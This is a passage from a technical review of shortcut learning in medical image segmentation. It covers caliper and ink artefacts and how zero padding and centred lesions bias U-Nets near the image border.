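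Lost calipers could account for some of that 29-point gap, but the two collections also come from different countries, scanners and annotators. Musah and colleagues attribute the gap to domain shift, but their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. By contrast, *FM-Adapt* used all 780 BUSI images and reports a Dice score of 93.6%, then 96.3% on an unseen breast collection that it describes as annotation-free. If that means free of burned-in marks, the model can't have depended on them much. A fairly easy way to settle the matter would be to train one network on BUSI with its calipers erased and another with them left in, then test both on BrEaST.

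The masks in BrEaST also partly depend on calipers, because radiologists drew each lesion's boundary to agree with the measurement markers from the original scan. The markers don't appear in the images, so a model can't use them as a shortcut, but any error in where the sonographer placed the calipers carries over into the masks.

### Erasing the marks or masking the surroundings

Several groups have built tools that remove caliper marks from thyroid ultrasound images. *Automated Removal of Caliper Annotations from Thyroid Ultrasound Images* describes a U-Net variant trained on pairs of images from before and after caliper placement to recover the unmarked image from the marked one. The network beat competing ones on measures of image quality, and expert reviewers saw no loss of diagnostic information. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports on a tool from a team led by Xiang Li at Northeastern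 University in Shenyang, in which one module finds the marks and a second fills them in. The first module located every mark, with an IoU of 98%, and the second reached a structural similarity of 99.7% on 1,017 images.

A score like 99.7% is less impressive than it looks if it covers the whole image, since most pixels never had a mark on them. Wang and colleagues also point out that with two-step tools, the repair depends heavily on how accurately the first step finds the marks. One-step tools don't need a separate map of the marks, but they are more likely to alter tissue that needed no repair.

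Neither thyroid report compares a segmentation network trained on cleaned images with one trained on marked images. Good image quality makes a benefit likely, and Yao and colleagues found a large benefit for boxes. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit for thyroid masks.

Text outside the scanned area is easier to deal with, because it covers no tissue. Scanners print patient details, probe orientation, depth and gain around the fan-shaped field of view. *OvAi Focus* (Tallone, Salis and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical device that removes this text before outlining ovaries and ovarian masses. One network finds the fan and blanks everything outside it. A second network, based on U-Net, labels the remaining pixels as normal ovary, fluid-filled mass or solid mass. On 259 test cases, the device reached Dice scores of 0.87 for whole masses, 0.85 for fluid-filled parts, 0.68 for solid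 parts and 0.62 for normal ovaries.

Tallone and colleagues say they use the mask to prevent shortcut learning, but they didn't test the device without it, so these scores don't show whether it helped. Their precaution follows work on classification, such as *BackMix* (2024), which treats text outside the fan as a shortcut for networks that identify the view in a heart scan. The mask also leaves in place any calipers inside the fan, which are the marks that lie on the outline.

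### Pen marks on tissue slides

Pathologists also circle or dot the interesting parts of a glass slide in pen, and if nobody wipes the slide before scanning, the ink ends up in the digital image. Lucassen, Blokx and Veta (2024), in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images*, point out that ink is more dangerous than dust or air bubbles, which can land anywhere, because it is usually close to the tissue that matters for the diagnosis.

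Ink interferes with separating tissue from empty glass, a routine first step in analysing slides. Many programs do this with Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best splits the pixels into two groups. Because ink is dark, the method groups it with the tissue. Schreiber, Denholm and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Artefact Removal and H&E-Stained Tissue Segmentation*, tested the method on 30 slides with pen marks or scanning artefacts, and it failed to exclude the artefacts from any of them. On two slides, the artefacts shifted the threshold so far that the method failed to detect the tissue.

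Their remedy uses colour instead of brightness. The standard stain turns tissue pink and purple, so a tissue pixel has more red and more blue than green. For each pixel they compute

T = max(R − G, 0) × max(B − G, 0)

and apply Otsu's method to T. A purple pixel with red 0.7, green 0.4 and blue 0.7 gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Black and grey ink have equal amounts of all three colours and get zero, as does green ink. This kept the tissue and excluded every artefact on 29 of the 30 slides, in the judgement of a single observer. It failed on the slide with pink ink, which has the same colour as the stain.

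None of this is shortcut learning, because Otsu's method doesn't train on labelled slides and so can't have learned to associate ink with disease. It just doesn't distinguish ink from other dark areas.

Lucassen and colleagues trained a network to segment tissue and ink separately. They pasted ink cut from the training slides at random positions on other slides, which gave the network more examples and weakened the link between ink and particular tissue. On 40 test slides, the network reached a Dice score of 0.981 for tissue and 0.912 for ink, though only eight of the slides had ink. It also marked ink on eight of the 32 slides without any. Five of these false detections were tiny, and the other three were a large dust particle, a printed symbol and a thick layer of skin. The skin error is the most worrying for a cleaning tool, because removing the supposed ink would remove tissue.

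Both teams warn that ink could bias a network trained to detect tumours, and the correlation Lucassen and colleagues describe makes this plausible. Neither team tested this by training such a network with and without ink. The evidence Lucassen and colleagues cite comes from classifiers of skin photographs.

### Rulers, ink and dark corners in skin images

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Its round lens often leaves the corners of the picture dark, an effect called vignetting. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) made masks of the artefacts in the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection. They found vignetting in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%) and surgical ink in 621 (2%). They didn't test how these artefacts affect a model, but others could do so by using the masks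 to erase one artefact at a time.

Most direct tests of dark corners and coloured marks so far have looked at classification. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) report that, in earlier work, large dark corners made classifiers more likely to diagnose melanoma. When they added artificial dark corners to clean training images, their classifier produced fewer false positives on images with real ones. They also describe an experiment in which only benign training images contained coloured patches. Adding patches to images of malignant lesions then made the classifier miss more cancers.

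These results don't carry over directly to segmentation, because a dark corner is background and a network is right to label it that way. The network is more likely to fail by mistaking a dark lesion at the edge of the image for a corner. Cropping the corners off is a common fix, but Pewton and colleagues note that it can cut away part of any lesion that isn't in the middle.

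## How zero padding tells a network where a pixel is

Zero padding is not visible in the image files, unlike calipers, ink and dark corners, and most researchers overlooked its side effects for years. In 2020, several groups showed that zero padding gives a convolutional network information about where each pixel lies in the frame. Whether that information helps or harms a network that labels pixels depends on why objects appear where they do.

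### A worked example

A one-dimensional image of seven pixels, each with the value 1, contains nothing that distinguishes one position from another. Zero padding adds a 0 at each end, and a filter then replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. The first pixel becomes (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, as does the last, and the other five stay at 1. In a second layer with the same padding and filter, the first pixel becomes (0 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 5/9 and the second becomes (2/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 8/9.

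| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 layer | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| After 2 layers | 5/9 | 8/9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8/9 | 5/9 |
| After 3 layers | 13/27 | 22/27 | 26/27 | 1 | 26/27 | 22/27 | 13/27 |
| After 4 layers | 35/81 | 61/81 | 75/81 | 79/81 | 75/81 | 61/81 | 35/81 |

After three layers, a pixel's value shows exactly how far it is from the nearer end. After four, the effect of the padding has reached the middle. The averaging filter is symmetric, so it produces the same values at both ends, but an asymmetric filter can produce different ones. For example, a filter that copies each pixel's left neighbour would turn the first pixel into 0 and leave the rest at 1. If the padding had repeated the edge value instead of adding zeros, every row of the table would contain only ones.

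Zero padding also breaks translation equivariance. Suppose the middle pixel is brighter, making the row 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1. One averaging layer turns it into 2/3, 1, 5/3, 5/3, 5/3, 1, 2/3. If the bright pixel moves two places to the left, the output becomes 4/3, 5/3, 5/3, 1, 1, 1, 2/3. An equivariant layer would have shifted the whole output two places to the left. Here the bump moved, but its leftmost value fell from 5/3 to 4/3, and the 2/3 at the right end stayed in place.

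Downsampling breaks equivariance in a different way. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that a strided layer's output shifts correctly only when the input shifts by a multiple of the stride. With five stride-2 layers in a row, the shift has to be a multiple of 32 pixels. Downsampling can therefore make a network's output change under small shifts, but it doesn't reveal where the border is, because a strided layer without zero padding produces the same value everywhere on a uniform image.

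Downsampling helps the border's effect reach further into the image. Each layer with 3×3 kernels carries the effect one position further into the feature map. A position spans two pixels of the original image after the map is first halved in size, and this distance doubles with each further halving. In a U-Net with four pooling layers and zero padding in every convolution, the effect reaches roughly 100 pixels in from each side, which covers all but the centre of a 256×256 image.

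### How far a network can use the border

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested how far from the image edge this effect reaches. They pasted a small photograph into the top left or bottom right corner of a black square, then added a black border of varying width around the square. The network had to classify which corner held the photograph. ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, succeeded even with a border of 128 pixels. BagNet, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed when the photograph was far from the edge. ResNet-18 can therefore use position anywhere in a standard 224×224 image, where no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

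A network can detect zero padding even around a black image, whose pixels are also zeros. The first layer cannot distinguish the padding from the image. But layers usually add a learned constant to their output, so the map that enters the second layer is no longer zero and differs from the zeros padded around it.

Kayhan and van Gemert also built a small classification task with vertical position as a deliberate shortcut. Each image showed a red block and a green block, and the network had to learn which was on the left. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. With zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on test images that kept this arrangement and 8.4% on images that reversed it. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the network had mostly learned the blocks' vertical position and ignored their order.

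The network did worse without padding, scoring 100% on one set and 0.2% on the other. Without padding, a three-pixel filter passes over an interior pixel three times but over the outermost pixel only once, and this difference also marks the edge. With a wider frame of zeros, every filter weight passes over every pixel, and the network scored 89.7% on both sets.

### Reading position from a trained network

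Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained on the unrelated task of classifying photographs. They froze the networks' weights and trained one extra convolutional layer, without padding, to turn the features into a pattern that brightens steadily from left to right. This target was the same for every photograph, so the content of the picture could not help predict it. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true patterns, where 1 is a perfect match.

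| Input to the extra layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 0.01 |
| VGG16 features | 0.74 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 |
| VGG16 features, padding removed | 0.38 |
| Features of a VGG network trained for segmentation | 0.98 |

On plain black images, the correlation was 0.75 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152, which confirms that the information came from the network. Position was also easier to read from deeper layers. With VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 using only the first block of layers to 0.66 using only the fifth. We would expect this if the signal starts at the border and spreads inward.

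The drop from 0.74 to 0.38 suggests that padding is a major source of position information, although Islam and colleagues removed the padding without retraining the network, so its filters were also processing unfamiliar input. Glocker and colleagues also showed, with race in chest X-rays, that a network doesn't necessarily use information that can be read from its features.

### Does the position signal help segmentation?

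Islam and colleagues tested whether networks use position by training VGG from scratch, with and without padding, on two tasks that require a label for every pixel. The first was salient object detection, in which the network marks the object that stands out most in a photograph. This task is scored with the F-measure, which combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of the object that the network found. A perfect score is 1. The second task was segmentation of the PASCAL VOC photographs.

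| Task and test images | Measure | With padding | Without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient objects, ECSSD | F-measure | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Salient objects, PASCAL-S | F-measure | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Salient objects, DUT-OMRON | F-measure | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | mIoU | 23.1% | 12.3% |

Islam and colleagues concluded that zero padding matters for such tasks because it carries position information. Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, objected that removing the padding also shrinks VGG16's last feature map from 7×7 to a single cell. A network can be expected to do badly when its deepest features have no spatial detail left.

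The salient object results support this objection. The network without padding had the same average error per pixel, 0.48, on all three collections. A uniform mid-grey mask would have an error of 0.5, so the network may hardly have been outlining objects.

The original team's follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), separated the effect of losing the padding itself from the effect of the lower resolution that results when unpadded feature maps shrink. The team trained three versions of a smaller VGG network on a new segmentation task. On images with a white background, the network reached an mIoU of 58.6% with zero padding, 9.6% without padding, and 49.2% without padding but with the shrunken maps interpolated to their usual size. Lost resolution therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the drop. On a black background, the corresponding scores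 were 64.1%, 9.2% and 61.9%, so lost resolution accounted for nearly all of the drop.

### A photograph on a grid

The new task let Islam and colleagues control where each object appeared. They divided a plain canvas into a grid of 3×3 to 13×13 cells and placed a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images in ten classes, in a random cell. The canvas was black, white or the average colour of the collection. The network had to label every pixel of that cell with the photograph's class and every other pixel as background. They tested each network with every validation photograph in every cell. The table shows mIoU for ResNet-18, where the versions without padding use interpolation.

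| Canvas | Padding | 3×3 grid | 7×7 grid | 13×13 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Zero | 70.9 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| Black | None | 69.0 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| White | Zero | 70.4 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| White | None | 67.5 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Average colour | Zero | 70.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| Average colour | None | 69.2 | 62.7 | 50.0 |

Padding helped in every case, and on the largest grid it helped far more on a white canvas (10.7 points) than on a black one (2.1 points). A black canvas consists of zeros, so it surrounds the photograph with something much like zero padding even when the network adds none. Removing padding did the most harm in cells near the border, but the harm extended to the centre.

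Each photograph was equally likely to appear in any cell, so its position gave no information about its class. Islam and colleagues still take the padded networks' better results as evidence that position information helps a network learn what objects look like, but the results may have simpler explanations. Without padding, filters pass over the edges less often, and interpolation shifts the features slightly out of line, as the team acknowledges.

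A fairer comparison changes the padding values but keeps the maps the same size. Islam and colleagues did this with DeepLabv3, a strong segmentation network, on the Cityscapes collection of German street scenes. The network scored 74.0% with zeros, 73.9% with mirrored image pixels and 69.1% with no padding. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6%, 71.9% and 63.7%. Networks need some padding, but on street scenes zeros and mirrored pixels work about equally well.

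Islam, Kowal and colleagues later found more direct evidence that a segmentation network uses position, in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021). They fed DeepLabv3 each street scene and its mirror image, then ranked the 2,048 channels of its deepest features by how much their average activity changed between the two images. Mirroring keeps the objects but moves them, so a channel that changes a lot may encode position. Setting the top 500 channels to zero cut mIoU from 74.0% to 64.7%, while zeroing 500 random channels cut it only to 70.5%.

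Mirroring an image also reverses the objects in it, which could change a channel's activity for reasons unrelated to position. To allow for this, Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with mirrored kernels and saw a similar pattern. Ranking by absolute change also favours channels that are very active in general, and removing those would hurt any network. The experiment makes it likely that the network relies on position, but doesn't show whether that reliance causes errors on new images.

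### Uneven padding and missed traffic lights

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, began studying padding after an unexplained failure. A traffic light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a driving video and missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was that the car had moved forward, which shifted the light vertically in the image.

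Researchers fed an object detector an image made entirely of zeros and averaged the feature maps at each layer. Because the image was blank, any pattern had to come from the network. The first map was uniform, the second had a border one pixel wide, and by the eighth layer the border had grown into lines moving inward. In the maps that the detector used for small objects, one such line raised the score for "background" across a band near the top of the image. A traffic light in this band got a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When the researchers shifted the image up or down, the detector found the light with a high score.

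Part of the cause was padding that the network applied unevenly. A row of four pixels with a zero at each end has six values. A three-pixel kernel with a stride of 2 covers values 1 to 3 and then 3 to 5, but has no room for another step, so it never uses the zero on the right. With five pixels there are seven values, so the kernel can also cover values 5 to 7 and uses both zeros.

For a network with five such layers, the padding is equal on all sides only if the image's width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32. The standard input size for image classifiers, 224×224, breaks this rule at every downsampling layer, so the kernels cover the padded zeros only at the top and left. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers on 225×225 images with no added picture content. The learned kernels became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

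Replacing the zeros with mirrored pixels and retraining raised the traffic light detector's average precision from 49.6% to 57.0% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The gain was much larger than in the classifiers, probably because photographs for classification usually have their subject near the middle. Although the detector draws boxes, its failure resembles the missed regions that Lin and colleagues warn about in segmentation.

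Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain how networks encode position. It can't be the whole explanation, because Islam and colleagues could read position from VGG16. That network halves its maps with 2×2 pooling that needs no padding, so by Alsallakh's formula it treats all sides of a 224×224 image equally. Uneven padding might help explain why Islam and colleagues got a higher correlation from ResNet-152. Most U-Nets pool as VGG16 does, so they avoid uneven padding if the image size divides evenly at every step.

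### Filters that detect the border

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for the individual filters that detect padding. They ran photographs through three widely used classifiers and recorded each filter's output along each of the four edges and in the interior. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the edge values with the interior values. The statistic is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

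An ordinary edge detector would also get a high value, because the boundary between an image and its padding looks like any other sharp edge. To distinguish padding detectors from edge detectors, the team also compared each filter's outputs at the image border with only its most extreme interior outputs, and counted the filter as padding-aware if both comparisons gave a value above 0.5.

| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters examined |
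|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

The counts depend on the threshold. At 0.4, ResNet-50 has 193 such filters. About three-quarters of those found at 0.5 respond to only one side of the image, which gives a network more information than the distance to the nearest edge alone would.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested what the filters do by replacing the zero padding with mirrored pixels for just those 81 filters of ResNet-50. This changed the network's average confidence in every class, by up to about 10%. It became less confident in "drum" and "backpack" and more confident in "cheetah" and several dog breeds. The same change to 81 random filters from the same layers had little effect on most classes.

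However, among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, out of 50,000, the original and altered networks classified only 67 differently. Border information seems to shift a classifier's confidence slightly but rarely change its answer. The effect could be larger for a segmentation network, which also has to label the pixels next to the border, but the team tested only classification.

### What later work confirms

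By 2024, researchers in other fields treated the link between zero padding and position as established, and their experiments supported it. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) studied networks that predict how objects will move. When given a constant image with no visual information, the network predicted accurately only with zero padding, one of four padding types tested.

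*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) provides stronger evidence, because its networks produce a value for every pixel. They are diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Kamb and Ganguli derived formulas for what such a network would generate if each output pixel depended only on the patch around it, including any padding in that patch. For zero-padded networks trained on three collections of small images, these formulas predicted individual outputs closely, with a median r² of about 0.9 (1 is a perfect match).

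On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a U-Net's outputs fitted better with a version of the theory in which each pixel's exact location is available, but a ResNet's did not. The ResNet's receptive field was at most 17×17 pixels in a 32×32 image, too small to connect the centre to the border, while the U-Net's covered the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the U-Net used exact position for faces because eyes, noses and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every picture. The same architecture didn't appear to do so on the other collections, so whether a network comes to depend on the position information that padding provides seems to depend on the training images.

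The size of the benefit is less certain than the mechanism. The large performance drops that Islam and colleagues first reported came mostly from smaller feature maps, and in the best-controlled comparison on street scenes, padding with zeros and padding with mirrored pixels gave almost the same results. These findings concern convolutional networks, whereas vision transformers usually receive position as an explicit input.

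### When position is a prior and when it is a shortcut

Murase and colleagues tested how useful position is on chest X-rays, where it ought to help most because lungs and hearts appear in much the same place in every image. Averaging the training masks and predicting that same average mask for every X-ray gives a Dice score of 0.81. The same method scores only 0.16 on heart MRI scans, which vary more.

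They trained U-Nets with zero padding on both kinds of image, with and without two extra input channels giving each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. They did the same with a four-layer network whose receptive field covers only a small part of the image. These are the Dice scores on clean test images, with the coordinates at their strongest setting.

| Network and training data | Without coordinates | With coordinates |
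|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 156 chest X-rays | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| U-Net, 10 chest X-rays | 0.881 | 0.902 |
| U-Net, 5 chest X-rays | 0.870 | 0.877 |
| U-Net, heart MRI from 70 people | 0.850 | 0.835 |
| Four-layer network, chest X-rays | just above 0.5 | about 0.9 |
| Four-layer network, heart MRI | below 0.1 | about 0.55 |

Coordinates helped greatly when the network was too small to recognise organs by their appearance, and slightly when it had few examples to learn from. A full-sized U-Net with enough data gained nothing from them, and switching its padding from zeros to mirrored pixels made no difference on clean images. When the team added noise to the test X-rays, the U-Net performed better with zero padding than with mirrored pixels, and coordinates helped in both cases. The U-Net apparently fell back on position when the tissue was hard to see.

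That fallback has a drawback, because the U-Net with coordinates lost more accuracy than the one without when Murase and colleagues shifted the images sideways. The U-Net without coordinates also did worse under large shifts, which they interpret as a sign that it used some position information from its padding. This second result is weaker evidence than the difference between the two networks, because a large shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame.

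The same cue therefore helped under noise and hurt under shifts. Whether it is a legitimate prior or a shortcut depends on why it predicts the label and whether that reason will still hold when people use the model. Lungs appear in a predictable place because of human anatomy and because radiographers position patients in a standard way, and both will normally hold for the next patient. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give retinal photographs and fixed security cameras as other cases where the border may be a useful reference. Kayhan and van Gemert, who designed a method to remove position information, also say that a network should use location when it truly separates the classes.

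At the other extreme, Murase and colleagues imagine a camera that can point in any direction. An object's position in the frame is then random, and any pattern in the training images comes from the habits of the people who took them. A network that learns this pattern may fail on images that other people framed differently.

Many collections fall between these extremes, and even a sound prior about position can be wrong for some people. In people with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the internal organs are mirrored, the heart usually points to the right, so a model that relies heavily on position would be most likely to fail on these patients. A skin lesion's position in a photograph has little to do with anatomy, because the lesion is in the middle of the frame when someone has pointed the camera at it.

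## Centred lesions and padded borders in skin images

Because photographers centre skin lesions, the area near the image border usually shows only healthy skin. In their 2024 study, Lin and colleagues argued that this habit and zero padding, each harmless alone, together create a shortcut. The zeros let the network distinguish pixels near the border from central ones, and in the training images nearly all pixels near the border are background. Labelling them all "background" adds almost nothing to the training loss, but a network that does so will miss lesion tissue that reaches the border.

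The argument depends on both centred lesions and zero padding. If lesions were spread evenly over the frame, the zeros would not predict the label, and without the zeros that the convolutions add, the network would find it harder to tell where the border is.

### Training on quarters

Lin and colleagues used ISIC 2017, a public collection of dermatoscope images with expert lesion masks. It has 2,000 images for training, 150 for validation and 600 for testing, and developers still use it as a benchmark, for example in *LCM-UNet* (2026). The experiment went as follows:

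1. They cut each image into four quarters and kept one at random. In this second version of the collection, a lesion from the middle of a photograph ends up against a border.
2. They resized all images and masks to 256×256 pixels.
3. They trained one standard U-Net on the original images and another on the quarters, with the same settings: 100 passes through the data, in batches of 16, with a training objective based on the Dice score.
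4. They divided the image into bands at increasing distances from the centre and computed the Dice score within each band.

The score of the U-Net trained on original images fell towards the border, while the score of the one trained on quarters stayed fairly steady across the image. Lin and colleagues plot both scores as curves but don't give the values. The curves run from roughly 25 to 125 pixels from the centre of the image, whose sides are 128 pixels from the centre. Lin and colleagues also report that the U-Net trained on original images could barely label any pixel at the very edge as lesion.

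They don't say whether these scores come from the original test images or from quartered ones. Suppose a network finds every lesion pixel in a band and wrongly marks 50 others. Its Dice score is 0.98 if the band contains 1,000 lesion pixels but only 0.67 if it contains 50. The outer bands of the original images contain little lesion, so almost any network would tend to score lower there. The outer bands of quartered images contain plenty of lesion, but only one of the two networks has trained on such images. In both cases, the difference between the two curves is better evidence than the slope of either one.

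### What else the quarters change

A round lesion 128 pixels wide in the centre of a 256×256 image covers 20% of the image and none of the border. Cutting the image into quarters leaves a quarter of the lesion in each piece, in the corner that was the centre of the original image. After resizing, the lesion still covers 20% of each piece, but it now takes up 25% of the border.

The lesion is now at the border, as intended, but it is also magnified to twice its width, and two straight cuts have removed three-quarters of its outline. A U-Net trained on whole lesions has had few such examples. Magnification alone should lower the score everywhere, so it doesn't easily explain a score that falls towards the border. The cuts are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the lesion is cut exactly where it touches the border. *AIM* (2025), which used off-centre crops to check whether an image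 classifier's masks favoured the centre, acknowledges a similar problem with photographs of birds, where a crop can remove the body and leave only the legs.

The experiment shows that a U-Net trained on centred lesions depends on where the lesion is, and that training on off-centre pieces corrects this. Because the padding never changed, the experiment doesn't show that the U-Net used the zeros to determine position. The photographs contain other clues to position, such as the dark corners that a dermatoscope often leaves. It's also possible that the U-Net wasn't detecting the border at all and had never learned what a cut-off lesion looks like.

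There is some indirect evidence that padding gives a network information about position. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) shifted images one pixel at a time and compared a U-Net's outputs for the same central region. The outputs were identical whenever the shift was a multiple of 16 pixels, as expected with four pooling layers. The study concluded that downsampling and zero padding, where a network has it, are the only apparent sources of position dependence in a U-Net. Downsampling doesn't reveal where the border is, so padding is the likely source of that information inside the network. The experiment can't rule out clues to position in the photographs themselves.

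An appendix figure in the study by Lin and colleagues, which shows a lesion moving towards the border, comes closer to a direct test. The U-Net's mask stays the same for the parts well inside the image but covers too little of the parts near the edge. A lesion can be moved without being enlarged, so the figure supports their claim about position. However, it is only an illustration, without scores, and the padding is again the same throughout. Lin and colleagues present it as showing how zero padding breaks translation equivariance, but it could only show this if a network with different padding behaved differently.

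A stronger experiment would train U-Nets with different kinds of padding on centred lesions, then test them on whole lesions of normal size near the edge. It should replace the zeros in the padding rather than remove the padding, because removing it also shrinks the feature maps, as Murase and colleagues pointed out.

### Moving whole objects to the edge

Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, had already run this kind of experiment on synthetic images. They placed handwritten digits on photographs and trained U-Nets to outline and classify each digit. The digits had the maximum possible brightness, so the task was easy. Every digit stayed entirely within the frame, even when it touched the edge.

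The digits stayed within the central 30% of the image's width and height in some training runs and outside the central 70% in others. Szabó and Horváth also trained U-Nets with toroidal padding, which continues the image past each edge with pixels from the opposite edge, so the feature maps stay the same size without added zeros. The table gives the average error on test images, measured as cross-entropy, the loss used in training.

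| Padding | Position of digits in training | Error at the centre | Error near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Central 30% | 0.00041 | 6.97 |
| Zeros | Outside central 70% | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |
| Toroidal | Central 30% | 0.00062 | 0.00156 |

(The test regions for toroidal padding were narrower: the innermost and outermost tenths of the image.)

With zero padding, a U-Net trained on central digits failed badly on digits near the edge. With toroidal padding, its error near the edge was less than three times its error at the centre. Cropping cannot explain the failure because the digits were whole, and centring alone cannot explain it because the training positions were the same with both kinds of padding. Centring did serious harm only in combination with zero padding, and Lin and colleagues propose that the same combination causes the problem in skin images.

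The size of the effect on digits doesn't predict its size on skin lesions. Cross-entropy has no upper limit and rises steeply when a network is confidently wrong, so an error thousands of times larger doesn't mean thousands of times more missed pixels. Skin lesions also have blurred outlines, unlike digits, and many are large. When Szabó and Horváth tested Mask R-CNN, a network that detects and outlines objects in ordinary photographs, its confidence fell as small objects approached the border, but not for objects covering more than a quarter of the image. Large objects often reach the edge of ordinary photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise them there. Whether the same holds for large skin lesions depends on how often the training lesions reach the edge.

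As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the skin experiment with different padding. Doing so would be easy, since the images are public and the network is small.

### Random cropping or different padding

Lin and colleagues recommend cropping the training images at random, so that lesions sometimes lie against the border. The zeros still mark the rim, but the rim no longer predicts "background". They say this removes the correlation completely, and in the example above it nearly does. The lesion covers 20% of the image both before and after cropping, but its share of the border rises from zero to 25%. Other crop sizes and lesion shapes would give different proportions. Cropping into quarters also puts most lesions in a corner, so a developer would do better to vary the position and size of the crop.

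They prefer this to reflection padding, which fills the frame with mirrored pixels, or replication padding, which repeats the outermost ones. Both leave a recognisable pattern at the border that a network could still learn to associate with background. They expect this to be harder than learning from zeros, but didn't test either alternative on skin images. Murase and colleagues' finding that reflection padding conveys position less effectively than zeros supports the expectation that it would weaken the shortcut without removing it.

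Szabó and Horváth measured the benefits and drawbacks of a similar remedy on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They retrained Mask R-CNN on images in which they shifted a randomly chosen object to the nearest border and wrapped the rest of the picture around. The table gives mean average precision for the object masks.

| Training images | Original test images | Test images with an object at the border |
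|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| Shifted | 29.4% | 25.3% |

Shifting recovered more than half of the loss at the border but lowered performance on the original images by two points. Szabó and Horváth suggest that this drop may come from artefacts of the shifting, such as the seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet. Random cropping avoids the seam, but it can cut off part or all of the object.

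They favour toroidal padding because it needs no change to the training images. In classification, it raised the accuracy of the VGG-16 network on 100 photographs with the subject at the border from 7% to 66%, while training on shifted images raised it to 62%. This comparison is biased towards toroidal padding because they moved the subjects by wrapping the photographs around, and a network with toroidal padding treats a wrapped photograph almost exactly like the original. The digit experiment is fairer because they moved the digits by choosing a different crop of a larger image.

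Removing the centre bias could also make some errors more likely. A MICCAI reviewer of the study by Lin and colleagues thought that a sample mask suggested a preference for dark areas, and asked how the U-Net would behave on darker skin or on images without a lesion. A U-Net that has learned to find lesions in corners might mistake a dark corner for a lesion, an error that is less likely if it has learned to label the border as background. Lin and colleagues replied that they didn't expect other biases in skin images to change their main conclusion, because lesions are centred regardless of rulers or hair. They defended their account of the shortcut in this reply, but didn't give the number of false positives that cropping adds.

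### How common is random cropping?

The reviewer who recommended rejecting the study wrote that random cropping was already very prevalent in machine learning, and that they had never read a paper that used centre-cropping. On this view, the field had largely solved the problem. The disagreement was partly about terminology. Lin and colleagues apologised for the confusion and explained that by "center-cropping" they meant building a collection of images with the target in the middle, not a step in training.

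They also replied that fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping, a figure from *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Mirikharaji and colleagues, 2022). The survey's full table, which Simon Fraser University hosts as *skin lesion segmentation*, covers 177 papers up to 2022 and lists each paper's augmentation (random changes to the training images).

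| Augmentation listed | Papers | Share of 177 |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, with or without other changes | 26 | 14.7% |
| Shifting or translation, but no cropping | 15 | 8.5% |
| Only other changes, such as flipping or rotation | 81 | 45.8% |
| None | 55 | 31.1% |

The figure is therefore correct, but a low estimate of how many developers moved lesions within the image. Among the 122 papers that list any augmentation, 21% list cropping, and 34% list either cropping or shifting. Some developers with no entry may have cropped their images without mentioning it. However, as Szabó and Horváth note, shifts in training are usually only a few pixels, and would rarely bring a central lesion to the border. Flipping, one of the most common entries, leaves a centred lesion in the centre.

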